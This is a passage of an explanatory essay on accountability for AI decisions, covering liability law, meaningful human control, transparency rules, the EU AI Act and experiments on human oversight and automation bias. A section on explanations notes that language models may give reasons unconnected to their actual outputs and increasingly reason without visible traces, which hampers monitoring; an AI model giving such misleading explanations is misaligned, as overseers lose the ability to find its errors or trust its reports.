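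Experts largely agree that the machine can't answer for the harm. In September 2026, *MIT Sloan Management Review* and Boston Consulting Group asked a panel whether "responsible governance that treats agents as autonomous decision makers will fail." SmarterArticles reports that 72 percent of the 29 experts who responded agreed, 17 percent disagreed and the rest were neutral. The law professor Simon Chesterman warned that saying agents "decide" makes it easier for companies and governments to avoid responsibility. Tshilidzi Marwala of the United Nations University strongly disagreed with the statement, and Katia Walsh of Apollo Global Management objected to treating agents as decision makers, but only when the stakes are high. The poll collected opinions from a small group of experts and did not measure whether companies that treat agents this way do worse.

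The article about the panel recommends naming an accountable person for every decision and governing the whole system, including the developer and the company that deploys it. SmarterArticles points out that companies will find the first much easier. If the named employee can't inspect, correct or stop the agent, the company has chosen its moral crumple zone in advance. Naming someone makes sense only if the company also gives that person real authority, and if the people who built and bought the system must still answer for their own decisions.

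### Who pays

The law can compensate victims without settling who deserves blame. SmarterArticles mentions a proposal from a group at Harvard to classify AI agents roughly as medieval English law classified dogs, foxes and wolves, so that liability falls on whoever actually controls them. Legislators have mostly adapted existing rules instead. A California law in force since January 2026 stops defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that they aren't liable because the system caused the harm autonomously. They can still argue that they took reasonable care or that the system didn't cause the injury.

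The European Union has extended product liability, under which a manufacturer pays for injuries from a defective product even if it wasn't at fault. The revised Product Liability Directive of 2024 expressly covers software, including AI, and applies to products that reach the market after December 9, 2026. A court can order a manufacturer to disclose evidence, and can presume that a product was defective if its technical complexity makes the defect too difficult to prove. When judging whether a product is defective, the court must also consider the product's ability to keep learning after it is sold. Matthias's elevator maker could therefore not escape liability just by pointing out that the elevator had changed its own program. Manufacturers have a defense if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, although member states can restrict this defense.

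In 2022, the European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, to help people who sue because someone was at fault. In some cases, it would have let courts presume that a defendant's fault had caused an AI system's harmful output, so that victims didn't have to reconstruct what happened inside the system. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and did so that October. Claims based on fault therefore still depend on each member state's national law.

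This matters most for people whom a machine treats badly without injuring them. The Product Liability Directive covers death, injury, and damage to property or data, but not discrimination or purely financial loss. If a defective program delayed Suarez's operation and he suffered a complication, he might have a claim against the program's manufacturer. Someone who lost a loan because an AI arbiter ignored a medical bankruptcy would have to rely on other laws. They might first need an explanation of the decision, which the bank's employee might be unable to give.

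## What must people know and be able to do to be in control?

A bank employee who sends out an AI system's loan refusal but can't explain the reason for it takes part in the decision without controlling it. Campaigners against autonomous weapons faced a similar problem. They wanted a person to stay in charge of each use of force, but an operator who presses a button whenever a light comes on has little control. So they demanded "meaningful human control." Many governments accepted the principle, but it didn't specify what engineers or commanders should do.

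Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, proposed an influential definition of control. They started from the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory that people are responsible for an action if the process that led to it could respond to reasons and was their own. A man with severe agoraphobia may see someone in the street who needs help and know that he should go out, but still be unable to, because his decision process doesn't respond well enough to reasons. A brainwashed person may respond to reasons, but those reasons are somebody else's. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat a machine as part of the process by which people act, and derive two necessary conditions for control, *tracking* and *tracing*.

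### Tracking

A system meets the tracking condition if it responds to the human moral reasons that matter in the situation and to the facts those reasons depend on. The term "tracking" comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick's account of knowledge. Suppose a tennis fan sees Federer win match point at Wimbledon, but rain has stopped play and the channel is showing last year's final. Federer later wins this year's match too, so the fan's belief that Federer won is true. But he would have believed this even if Federer had lost, so he doesn't know who won.

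For a weapon that must not fire on children, tracking the facts means that:

- if children were at the target, the system would register them;
- if no children were there, it would not register any.

The system must also track people's reasons, so that it would behave differently if the relevant people had good reason to change the plan. A single correct output doesn't prove either kind of tracking. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe an image classifier that seemed to distinguish wolves from huskies but was detecting snow, because most wolf photographs had snow in the background, so it would have labeled a husky in the snow a wolf.

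The reasons can come from someone other than the operator. A self-driving car should follow society's traffic rules even if its owner disagrees with the speed limits. But the definition doesn't specify which reasons are relevant, so someone has to decide. The hospital has to decide whether Webster's age counts for or against her before it can check whether the program is under control.

The reasons can also be bad ones. A commander who wants to carry out an unlawful attack might deliberately use a weapon that can't comply with the laws of war. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven think both conditions hold in this case, since the weapon does what she wants and she knows what she is doing. Her meaningful control therefore makes her clearly guilty, though it doesn't make the attack right.

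### Tracing

The tracing condition requires at least one person who designs or uses the system to be in a position to understand what it can do and how it might affect the world. That person must also be in a position to understand that others may rightly blame them for those effects. They don't have to be present when the machine acts.

The same person must understand both the machine's limits and their own responsibility for its use. Suppose a weapon's programmers know its limits but assume the commander is responsible for its use, while the commander accepts that responsibility but overestimates the weapon. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven think that the weapon is then out of control and that there is a responsibility gap, even though everyone means well.

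Tracing also creates duties before anything goes wrong. Modern airliners have systems that steer them away from other aircraft in an emergency. A pilot should find out before takeoff whether the system will let him do what he may need to do, and its designers should make that possible. He can't inspect everything himself, so he relies on engineers and mechanics. If one of them failed to do their part, responsibility for an accident may be traced back to them.

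This is a lot to ask in practice. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven cite former war crimes prosecutor Dan Saxon's list of what a general would have to consider before launching an autonomous drone. It includes whether the drone can obey the law in that particular place, whether the enemy could take it over, and whether her staff could shut it down at once. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven doubt that present commanders can judge all this. They also advised, eighteen days before the crash in Tempe, that anyone who asks drivers to supervise an automated car should first find out whether drivers are able and motivated to do it.

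### Pressing a button without control

Suppose the bed program learned from ten years of the hospital's records. During that time, staff often postponed operations when no interpreter was free, so the program ranks patients lower if they need an interpreter. At six in the morning the screen shows Webster's name beside a green light, and a deputy presses "confirm," as she does every day.

Tracking fails because the program would have given Suarez the bed if he had spoken fluent English and had the same medical record. Nobody at the hospital thinks patients should lose a bed because they need an interpreter, and Goldberg thinks that need counts in favor of giving them the bed.

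Tracing fails too, because nobody both understands the program and accepts responsibility for what it does. The deputy doesn't know how the program ranks patients and thinks she is only recording its decision. The engineers know it may copy old habits, but they assume a doctor reviews every case. The bed committee expects to answer for admissions, but believes the program ranks patients only by medical need.

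### Control with nobody there

Now suppose the hospital buys a different program, which assigns beds overnight while nobody is watching. The committee wrote the program's rule, which gives the bed to the patient with the greater medical need. If two patients' needs are about equal, the program leaves the decision to Dr. Goodwill. Staff tested it on several hundred old cases, changing one fact at a time, and found that medical need affected the ranking but the patient's language, insurance and relatives did not. Dr. Goodwill knows that the program makes mistakes when the notes are out of date, so she has a nurse check them every evening. She has also agreed to answer for the program's assignments.

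At three in the morning, the program assigns a bed to a patient whose lungs are failing, ahead of one who needs only observation. Both conditions are met even though nobody pressed a button, because the program responded to the reasons the hospital had endorsed and its decision can be traced back to Dr. Goodwill.

The hospital achieved this partly by keeping hard cases away from the program. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven recommend the same approach for automated cars, which could have their own lanes if they can't deal safely with cyclists. This kind of control can disappear even if the software doesn't change. If Dr. Goodwill retires and nobody explains the program to her successor, it may keep making the same assignments after everyone who understood it has gone.

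### Three arguments for transparency

Dr. Goodwill would have needed some understanding of the program to meet the tracing condition. That is one reason to want transparency, but "transparency" covers several kinds of information, and people need different kinds for different purposes.

People affected by a decision need enough information to contest it. Suarez needs to know which facts counted against him and what would have changed the result. The program's source code would be useless to him. If he learns that he lost the bed because he needs an interpreter, he can object that this shouldn't count, or point out that his daughter will interpret for him.

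Overseers need information that helps them find errors. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) deliberately trained the wolf classifier badly for an experiment. They showed 27 machine learning students ten of its predictions, eight of them correct, and ten students trusted it. After seeing which parts of each picture the classifier had used, only three still did. This was a small test with an obvious flaw, but it shows how an explanation can expose a mistake in a system that scores well. *Artificial intelligence as a moral agent* (Czyszczoń, 2025) reports the stronger claim that nobody can effectively control or certify a system without comprehensible explanations of its decision rules. That goes too far, since the hospital learned a good deal about its second program just by changing the facts and watching the results.

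Investigators need information to help them assign responsibility. Gonzalez Fabre, Camacho Ibáñez and Tejedor Escobar (2020), in *Moral control and ownership in AI systems*, point out that AI systems are often networks of machines that pass information and decisions to each other and to people. They argue that there must be a detailed record of what went into each machine, what it did and what came out. Suppose one program summarizes Suarez's scan, another uses the summary to estimate his chance of survival, and the bed program uses the estimate. If the summary misstated the stage of his cancer, the records would show where the error began. Investigators would then know whom to ask, though the records wouldn't show whether anyone was careless.

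### People are opaque too

Zerilli, Knott, Maclaurin and colleagues (2019) argue in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* that many demands for transparency apply a double standard. A judge explains her decision by giving reasons, and people accept them without asking what happened in her brain, even though the reasons may not be what really moved her. Zerilli and colleagues think explanations of machine decisions should also be given in terms of reasons, and that it is unfair to demand much more.

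This is a good objection to anyone who would reject a program merely because they can't follow every calculation inside it. If an opaque program saved more patients than an equally opaque doctor, rejecting it for its opacity alone would mean more deaths. But none of the three arguments requires anyone to follow every calculation. Suarez wants reasons he can dispute, and he could demand those from Dr. Goodwill too.

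There are also reasons to ask more of the program than of a doctor in some respects. Dr. Goodwill might sincerely say that she chose Webster because of her frailty, when she was really influenced by knowing that Webster's son is a surgeon. Nobody can erase that knowledge and have her decide again, but the hospital can easily rerun a program without the information. A program's mistake also tends to affect more people, because thousands of hospitals may use the same program, while a doctor's prejudice affects only her own patients. When a test is easy and the possible harm is widespread, it is reasonable to insist on the test even though people couldn't pass it.

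### Explanations can be wrong

As Brophy warned, a language model's explanation may cite reasons that had no part in producing its answer. Such an explanation is worse than none, because an overseer who finds it convincing may stop looking for errors. Overseers can also read the text in which a model works through a problem, but this offers less protection than it used to. The UK AI Security Institute (2026) reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that the most advanced models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning.

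The problem weakens the argument about finding errors the most, since an overseer needs to know what actually caused the output. She should therefore rely more on tests that change the inputs than on the model's explanations. The argument about contesting decisions still partly holds. If the hospital adopts the model's explanation as its official reason, Suarez can challenge that reason whatever happened inside the model, much as people appeal against a judge's written reasons without knowing her private motives. But if he wins and the hospital runs the same model again, he may be rejected again for the reason that the explanation left out. The argument about responsibility is the least affected, because a log of inputs and outputs doesn't depend on the model's explanations.

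### A right not to be judged by a machine alone

European law already gives people some of this protection. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, a law authorizes it, or the person explicitly consents. In the contract and consent cases, the person can still demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. The rules are tighter for sensitive data such as medical records. A European hospital that let a program alone assign the bed from those records would generally need Suarez's explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest.

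Guidance from Europe's data protection authorities partly closes the loophole that the word "solely" seems to leave, where a hospital could pay someone to press "confirm." A token approval doesn't count as human involvement, and the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice also held that calculating a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score.

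The European Commission has proposed replacing the right in Article 22 with a provision setting out when automated decisions are allowed, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard. *The Digital Omnibus*, from the digital rights network EDRi, describes this as a weakening of one of the GDPR's key safeguards and reports that an early compromise draft among the member states left the change out. A later draft again referred to a right not to be subject to automated processing except under certain conditions, according to Agence Europe's *Cyprus Presidency of EU Council presents revised proposal on simplification of GDPR*. The member states agreed on their position on October 21, 2026, and White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reports that negotiations with the other EU institutions come next. The existing Article 22 applies until those negotiations produce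 a new law.

### What an overseer must be able to do

Article 22 can bring a person into the decision, but it says little about what that person needs. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act is more specific. It covers "high-risk" systems, which include many of those used in hiring, lending and medicine. Under the text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, providers must supply these systems in a form that enables overseers, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to:

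- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for faults and unexpected behavior;
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene, or stop the system safely with a "stop" button or something similar.

When a system identifies people remotely from biometric data such as their faces, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Legislators can waive this requirement for police, border and asylum authorities if they consider it disproportionate.

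The deputy who pressed "confirm" lacked most of these abilities. Even if she had them all, the program might not be under meaningful human control. Article 14 covers whether an overseer understands the machine, but not whether she understands that she will have to answer for it. Its purpose is also to reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, which is narrower than making the system respond to every relevant moral reason. A program could satisfy Article 14 and still rank patients by a rule that nobody at the hospital would defend.

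The provision on automation bias is the weakest of the five. People who are aware of a bias may still be unable to resist it, and whether overseers catch errors is a separate question. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that the law's focus on providers doesn't adequately address how design and context cause the bias, and that a duty to enable awareness is hard to enforce. Even the best on-screen warning can fail if a hospital gives the deputy forty cases an hour.

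### When the duties begin

None of these duties apply yet. Many were due to start on August 2, 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. For the uses listed in Annex III of the AI Act, such as hiring, credit scoring and emergency triage, they now start on December 2, 2027. For AI in products covered by certain EU safety laws, including many medical devices, they start on August 2, 2028. The Commission may also limit the duties for some of these products where other EU laws protect people equally well.

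Systems already on the market before the relevant date, and later copies of the same model, are exempt unless their design changes significantly. A private hospital could therefore buy a bed program in 2029 that meets none of Article 14's requirements, if the maker first sold that model in early 2027 and has not changed its design since. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030.

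The same regulation relaxed a duty to train staff. Companies that supply or use AI previously had to ensure that their staff understood it well enough. Now they only have to take measures to support that understanding, and need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. For high-risk systems, a separate provision will still require organizations to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, but that provision has been postponed along with Article 14.

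### The United Nations resolution

Outside Europe, the commitments are much vaguer. On October 6, 2026, the UN Human Rights Council adopted Resolution 63/15 without a vote. The law professor Yuval Shany, writing in the Institute for Ethics in AI's *Towards a global AI human rights law*, calls it the Council's first detailed resolution devoted only to AI and human rights. In the preamble, the Council states that human dignity and human agency should remain central to how people design, use and govern AI. It also calls for transparency and explainability, accountability, "meaningful human oversight" and effective remedies. In the operative paragraphs, it asks states to consider human rights when they write their own AI rules and to address the harm that AI systems do.

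Shany welcomes the resolution but thinks it falls short in several ways. The Council's resolutions don't bind states, so Suarez couldn't use this one to make a hospital explain its decision. But when a government proposes to let machines decide alone, campaigners can cite a text that no member of the Council forced to a vote.

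## Does human oversight catch bad machine decisions?

The Human Rights Council called for meaningful human oversight, and the EU's AI Act will require providers to make oversight possible. Both assume that a person who watches a machine will usually notice when it goes wrong. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2022) surveyed 41 policies on governments' use of algorithms that rely on this assumption. He thinks the assumption is mostly false and that the policies therefore do harm.

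### Green's argument

Green's criticism has two steps:

1. People can't reliably do what oversight rules ask of them.
2. A rule that relies on them therefore makes a flawed algorithm look safe without fixing it.

The first step draws on research into automation bias, which leads to two sorts of error. An error of commission is following wrong advice, as when the deputy confirms that Suarez should lose the bed because he needs an interpreter. An error of omission is missing a problem that the machine didn't flag, as when a nurse doesn't check on a patient because no alarm has sounded. Green doubts that training can do enough to prevent these errors. Working conditions can add to the problem. *Green: Can having a human reviewer make algorithms fairer?* (Hindi, 2025) quotes him as saying that overseers are often "on a tight schedule" and have many cases to review.

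The second step is about the organizations that buy algorithms. Suppose the hospital's managers learn that their program sometimes penalizes patients who need interpreters. If nobody reviewed its decisions, they would face pressure to repair it or stop using it. With the deputy reviewing them, the managers can say that she will catch the bad cases, and they can blame her when she doesn't. Green thinks oversight rules legitimize faulty tools in this way and shift blame to frontline staff, who become the moral crumple zones that Elish described.

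He would rely on *institutional oversight* instead. Before using an algorithm, a government agency would have to justify using one at all and provide evidence that its proposed human oversight works. The public would then review the justification, and the agency could go ahead only with democratic approval.

This proposal doesn't depend on the strongest version of Green's first step. Even if some reviewers catch some errors, an agency that has never tested its reviewers has no good reason to rely on them. But if people can oversee machines well under the right conditions, legislators should try to create those conditions and also regulate what agencies buy.

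### How often people follow bad advice

Estimates of automation bias vary a lot with the task. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared people at the United States Military Academy with the general public. Participants answered an identification question, saw an AI system's advice, and could then change their answer. The researchers counted a switch to incorrect advice as automation bias, and the rates in the two samples were only 9.0 and 3.9 percent. However, the experiment measured only errors of commission, and participants committed to an answer before seeing the advice. The deputy, by contrast, sees the program's answer first and may never form one of her own.

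The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomized experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels suggested by an AI system. They were less likely to correct a wrong label when correcting it took extra effort or when they had a favorable attitude toward AI. So if a hospital lets the deputy confirm a decision with one click but makes her fill in a form to override it, it should expect her to correct fewer errors.

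The effect of time pressure is less clear. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of AI in pathology, describes earlier research as inconclusive about whether time pressure, inexperience and workload consistently cause automation bias. Green's overworked reviewers may well make more mistakes, but giving them more time wouldn't necessarily solve the problem.

### Judges and risk scores

Courts are a good place to study oversight, because researchers can check whether released defendants later missed a court date or were arrested again. American judges often see a risk score before deciding, but they don't have to follow it. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026) reviews the evidence on how these scores affect decisions, though the review isn't systematic and most of the studies come from the United States.

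In laboratory studies, algorithms had a modest effect on people's predictions. Participants in one experiment changed their prediction in 7 percent of cases after seeing the algorithm's advice. In another, which Green ran with Yiling Chen, advice made people more accurate, but still significantly less accurate than the algorithm alone. The advice also affected predictions about black and white defendants differently when their risk was high.

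The best evidence about real judges comes from a randomized field trial (sample size 1,891) of the Public Safety Assessment, which calculates a defendant's risk from nine factors. Judges who saw the tool's recommendations followed them 70 percent of the time. But they did not differ significantly from judges who decided without the tool in their rates of false positives (predicting a new offense that doesn't happen) or false negatives (failing to predict one that does).

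Judges would have made many of the same decisions without the tool, so the 70 percent figure doesn't show that they deferred to it. The lack of improvement doesn't show that oversight failed either, because the trial compared judges who had the tool with judges who didn't. A test of oversight would compare judges who had the tool with the tool alone. Another analysis that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi review comes closer to this. It found that the tool's bail recommendations were too harsh and had a higher error rate than judges deciding alone. The two results suggest that judges protected some defendants from the tool's mistakes, even though the tool didn't make the judges more accurate.

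Some judges are much better than others at catching an algorithm's mistakes. Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang studied 62 judges who could override an algorithm's recommendations, and found that some outperformed it. The better judges seem to have made good use of facts that the algorithm didn't have. For example, they were less likely to release defendants whose cases had aggravating circumstances. The weaker judges overrode the algorithm in the wrong cases. They were more likely to jail people with out-of-state addresses, although such an address did little to predict misconduct before trial.

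Overrides can also introduce prejudice. Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac found that Virginia judges' departures from a sentencing tool's advice depended partly on the defendant's age, job, marital status and race. The departures associated with race meant longer sentences for black defendants.

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi see no sign that judges rely too much on these tools, and the Virginia tool's influence declined over time. This is good evidence against the idea that professionals always defer to a machine. But most of the tools that courts use produce simple statistical scores, and a judge may find it harder to disregard a language model's persuasive paragraphs about a defendant than a number.

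### Overriding discriminatory advice

People often expect human reviewers to stop a machine from discriminating. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024) reports a 2023 test of this with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Germany and Italy. Each professional saw twelve pairs of job or loan applicants and chose one from each pair. The applicants were real people who had done arithmetic for pay or decided how much of a loan to repay, which let the researchers pay the professionals more for choosing well.

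Some professionals decided alone. Others got advice from a "fair" AI, which ignored gender and nationality, or from a "generic" AI, which considered both and favored men and Germans. The researchers told those with AI advice which kind they had, and warned those with the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair AI than the discriminatory one. Even when the AI gave one applicant a clearly higher grade, they chose that applicant only about 55 percent of the time, although most of them would have earned more by always following the advice. Rejecting advice this often did not prevent discrimination, because the advice still affected whom they chose. Professionals who decided alone tended to favor women. With the fair AI this preference disappeared, and with the discriminatory AI they favored men instead.

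Making the AI fair reduced gender bias more than warning people about the AI did, but it did not reduce bias by nationality. In follow-up interviews, thirteen of the professionals discussed how they decide at work. They tended to put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness, and they wanted clearer guidance on when to override an AI. The European Commission's EU Policy Lab (2025) concluded from the experiment that human oversight alone isn't enough to prevent discrimination.

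*No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025), a later American experiment, found much closer agreement with biased advice. The 528 participants reviewed a series of shortlists for sixteen occupations, with four minutes per shortlist to read five résumés and choose three people to interview. With no AI advice, or with advice that favored no racial group, they chose white and non-white candidates at equal rates. When the simulated AI was severely biased, they chose the candidates it favored about 90 percent of the time, so some people did resist (University of Washington, 2025). But even participants who thought the advice was poor were sometimes influenced by it.

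One intervention helped. Participants who first took a test of their unconscious associations between race and status were 13 percent more likely to select candidates who didn't fit the usual stereotypes. This suggests Green may be too pessimistic about training, but it doesn't show whether the effect would last for months in a real job.

The experiment was also a hard test of oversight. The researchers made the candidates about equally qualified, so participants could follow the AI without choosing anyone obviously worse. Each participant saw only four shortlists, two of them with biased advice. If an AI recommends two white men for one job, a reviewer can't easily tell whether that is prejudice or coincidence. The pattern becomes clear only when someone compares hundreds of recommendations, and a person who approves them one at a time may never do that.

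Oversight worked better in a study of recruiting. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) compared the candidates an AI recommended to recruiters with those the recruiters then clicked on or contacted. On a scale where higher scores mean fairer treatment of men and women, the AI's recommendations scored at most 0.699, and the recruiters' selections from them scored 0.791. Recruiters who searched without recommendations scored slightly higher, at 0.813. The recruiters therefore removed much of the AI's bias, but on this measure they would have done at least as well without its recommendations.

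All these studies need a standard of fairness for judging whether a reviewer failed, and people disagree about that standard. *Automation bias in the AI Act* points out that a company may measure fairness in hiring statistically, while European courts have relied more on context and judicial intuition. If a reviewer accepts a decision that a court would call discriminatory, she may have deferred to the machine, or she may share the company's idea of fairness.

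### Explaining a machine's bias to its users

If reviewers can't see that a machine is biased, one remedy is to show them. Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, asking 48 Americans with no legal expertise to read profiles of offenders and decide whether to grant parole. The researchers adapted the profiles from real criminal records so that race and sex had no connection with reoffending.

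Every participant made decisions under three conditions: alone, with a recommendation from an AI, and with a recommendation plus a chart showing how biased the AI was and which features contributed to the bias. The AI was simulated, and its recommendations were designed to be right half the time, which is no better than chance.

| | Alone | With AI | With AI and bias chart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions per person | 8 | 16 | 32 |
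| Accuracy | 60.2% | 59.4% | 59.8% |
| Accuracy gap between races | 26.6 points | 16.7 points | 11.1 points |
| Accuracy gap between sexes | 24.5 points | 17.2 points | 11.0 points |
| Agreement with the AI | n/a | 58.9% | 56.6% |
| Usability score (out of 100) | 75.8 | 72.8 | 65.2 |

Daish and colleagues conclude that the chart made decisions fairer. The share of parole denials that went to people who did reoffend also rose, from 45 percent when participants decided alone to 63 percent with the chart. But overall accuracy stayed the same, and the small fall in agreement with the AI could easily be due to chance. Even when the chart warned of bias, participants agreed with the worthless recommendations more often than someone who ignored them would have, which is about half the time, so they gave them some weight. Participants also found the chart harder to use.

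The smaller gaps may reflect the number of decisions rather than fairness, because participants made more decisions in each successive condition. A person who treats everyone alike will still judge one group more accurately than the other by luck, and this gap tends to shrink as the number of decisions grows. If someone is right 60 percent of the time whatever the offender's race, the average gap from luck alone would be about 27 points after 8 decisions, 20 after 16 and 14 after 32. The gaps in the experiment were close to these or smaller. Daish and colleagues say a simulation they ran beforehand found no significant effect of this kind. An experiment with the same number of decisions in every condition would be more convincing.

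### When a reviewer adds errors

A reviewer who corrects many of a machine's mistakes can still make its decisions worse overall. Suppose a program makes 1,000 yes-or-no decisions and gets 40 of them wrong. A reviewer checks them all and corrects 20 of the 40 errors, but she also overrides 24 of the 960 correct decisions, or 2.5 percent. The number of errors rises from 40 to 44.

She does this even though she is quite good at her job and is twenty times as likely to override a wrong decision as a right one. But the program makes twenty-four right decisions for every wrong one, so she has many more chances to wrongly override a right decision than to correct a wrong one.

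Some errors do more harm than others. If each missed error does more than 1.2 times as much harm as a wrong override (24 divided by 20), her review still reduces harm, before counting the cost of her time. Suppose a program decides which head scans need urgent attention, and the reviewer checks only the scans it has classed as normal. A patient with a bleed in the brain may die if she misses an error, whereas a wrong override means a doctor spends a few minutes on a healthy scan. The reviewer may therefore be well worth having even if she increases the total number of errors.

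In general, review reduces harm if

*p* × *s* × *L* > (1 − *p*) × *f* × *W* + *R*

where

- *p* is the proportion of the machine's decisions that are wrong;
- *s* is the proportion of those errors that the reviewer corrects;
- *f* is the proportion of correct decisions that she wrongly overrides;
- *L* is the average harm from an error she leaves in place;
- *W* is the average harm from a wrong override;
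- *R* is the cost of reviewing one case, in the same units as the harm.

Whether review is worthwhile can depend on its cost. If a missed error is twice as bad as a wrong override, the reviewer in the example prevents harm equal to 40 wrong overrides and makes 24, for a net benefit equal to avoiding 16 wrong overrides. Her work is worthwhile only if checking all 1,000 cases costs less than that benefit is worth.

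Better machines make the reviewer's job harder. The same person, with the same skill, would help a poor program and harm an excellent one:

| Machine's errors per 1,000 | Errors corrected | Correct decisions overridden | Errors after review | Review reduces harm if a missed error is worse than a wrong override by a factor of more than |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | 22.5 | 72.5 | 0.45 |
| 40 | 20 | 24 | 44 | 1.2 |
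| 10 | 5 | 24.75 | 29.75 | 4.95 |

This table probably overstates how hard it is to oversee accurate machines, since a reviewer who knows that a program is rarely wrong may override it less often. But she may then also catch fewer of its errors.

The hospital can reduce errors by choosing which cases Dr. Goodwill reviews. Suppose the program can identify 200 doubtful cases that contain 30 of its 40 errors. If she reviews only those, she corrects 15 errors and wrongly overrides about 4 correct decisions, which leaves about 29 errors instead of 44. The hospital's second program already does roughly this by leaving near ties to her.

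Few organizations know how good their reviewers are. A hospital could find out by slipping old cases with known answers into the deputy's queue, some with the program's decision reversed, and counting how many errors she corrects and how many she adds. Green wants agencies to produce this kind of evidence. The test works only for questions with a known answer, such as whether a scan shows a bleed, so it can't score the deputy's choice between Webster and Suarez. The formula also holds only if overriding a wrong answer produces the right one, which is true of yes-or-no decisions but not of a ranking of ten patients.

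### What effective oversight needs

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, offer a framework for designing oversight that works. They judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe, so a reviewer who only satisfies a regulation doesn't count as effective. They describe three increasingly demanding things that oversight may achieve:

- **Handover**: a person takes over when the machine fails or reaches the limits of its competence.
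- **Error detection**: a person identifies bad outputs and decides whether to override them.
- **Synergy**: a person overrides bad outputs and leaves good ones alone, up to the point where the person and machine together do better than either would alone.

The reviewer in the calculation achieves some error detection but not synergy. The safety driver in Tempe failed at handover.

Successful oversight depends on human, technical and organizational factors. Human factors include the overseer's knowledge, skill and motivation. Technical factors include the machine's reliability, its warnings, and how clearly it shows uncertainty. Organizational factors include time, resources and a clear division of responsibility. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) cites a similar account, in which an individual overseer needs the power to intervene, enough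 knowledge to see when she should, control over her own actions (which she may lack if exhausted or drunk), and the motivation to do the job properly.

Oversight can easily go wrong, even with willing experts. In one set of workshops, four small groups of psychologists and computer scientists had twenty minutes to oversee an AI that had graded 82 student answers. Many participants tried to check every answer themselves, which would have left them less than fifteen seconds for each, and found this ineffective and frustrating. They wanted to know what their role was and where the AI was likely to be wrong, so they could concentrate on those answers.

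Gaube and colleagues also argue that one overseer is often not enough, and distinguish at least three layers of oversight. In the *real-time* layer, someone checks individual outputs before they do harm, as when a radiologist corrects an AI's report on a patient. In the *systemic* layer, developers look at many outputs together and retrain or redesign the system. In the *compliance* layer, someone such as a hospital compliance officer enforces regulations and contracts. Developers in the systemic layer would have the best chance of discovering that the bed program penalizes patients who need interpreters, since the deputy sees only one morning's patients.

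Researchers have tested only parts of this framework, and nobody has yet shown that adopting all of it helps an organization catch more bad decisions. Gaube and colleagues acknowledge that the conditions for effective oversight are not yet understood.

Researchers have tested error detection the most, including in the experiments on hiring and on correcting labels, with very uneven results. The courtroom studies are relevant to synergy, but the field trial found no significant improvement over judges working alone, and Green and Chen's participants did worse than the algorithm. Vaccaro and colleagues' 2024 meta-analysis examines synergy across many other tasks. None of these experiments tested handover.

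On the human factors, Wilson and colleagues tested a brief exercise on unconscious bias, and the experiment with 2,784 people linked attitudes toward AI to missed errors. That experiment also tested a technical factor, the effort needed to make a correction. Daish and colleagues tested another technical factor with their bias chart. The organizational factors have been tested much less. The professionals in Germany and Italy asked for better guidance on overriding the AI, but Gaudeul and colleagues didn't test whether guidance would have helped them.

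Almost all of these experiments concern the real-time layer. Gaudeul and colleagues came closest to testing the systemic layer, because they compared a fair model with a discriminatory one while people reviewed both. None of the experiments tested whether a compliance officer makes any difference, or whether Green's institutional oversight works. An agency that took his advice would therefore need to collect evidence about its approval process as well as its reviewers.

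## How could a machine help people deliberate about right and wrong?

The reviewers in these experiments mostly reacted to an answer that a machine had already given. A machine could also take part earlier, in joint deliberation, where people and the machine exchange reasons before anyone decides. Researchers have proposed several designs, which differ in who supplies the principles, who supplies the reasons and who gives the verdict. The choice between Webster and Suarez is a useful test for four of these designs.

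### An adviser that applies the user's own principles

In *The Artificial Moral Advisor*, Giubilini and Savulescu (2017) start by noting that people often fall short of their own standards. A shopper who cares about animals may buy the wrong eggs because she has no time to research farms. People who believe in equality may still have racist intuitions that distort their judgments. Others may know what they should do but fail to do it, sometimes for reasons as trivial as low blood sugar.

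Giubilini and Savulescu model their remedy on the *ideal observer*, an idea the philosopher Roderick Firth developed in 1952. In Firth's theory, calling an act right means roughly that an ideal observer would approve of it. This observer knows every non-moral fact, can hold them all in mind at once, has no personal stake or passions, and is always consistent, but is otherwise an ordinary person. No human fits this description, but Giubilini and Savulescu think software could help people come closer to it.

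Unlike Firth's observer, their adviser starts from the user's values, so all its advice takes the form "If these are your principles, you should do this."

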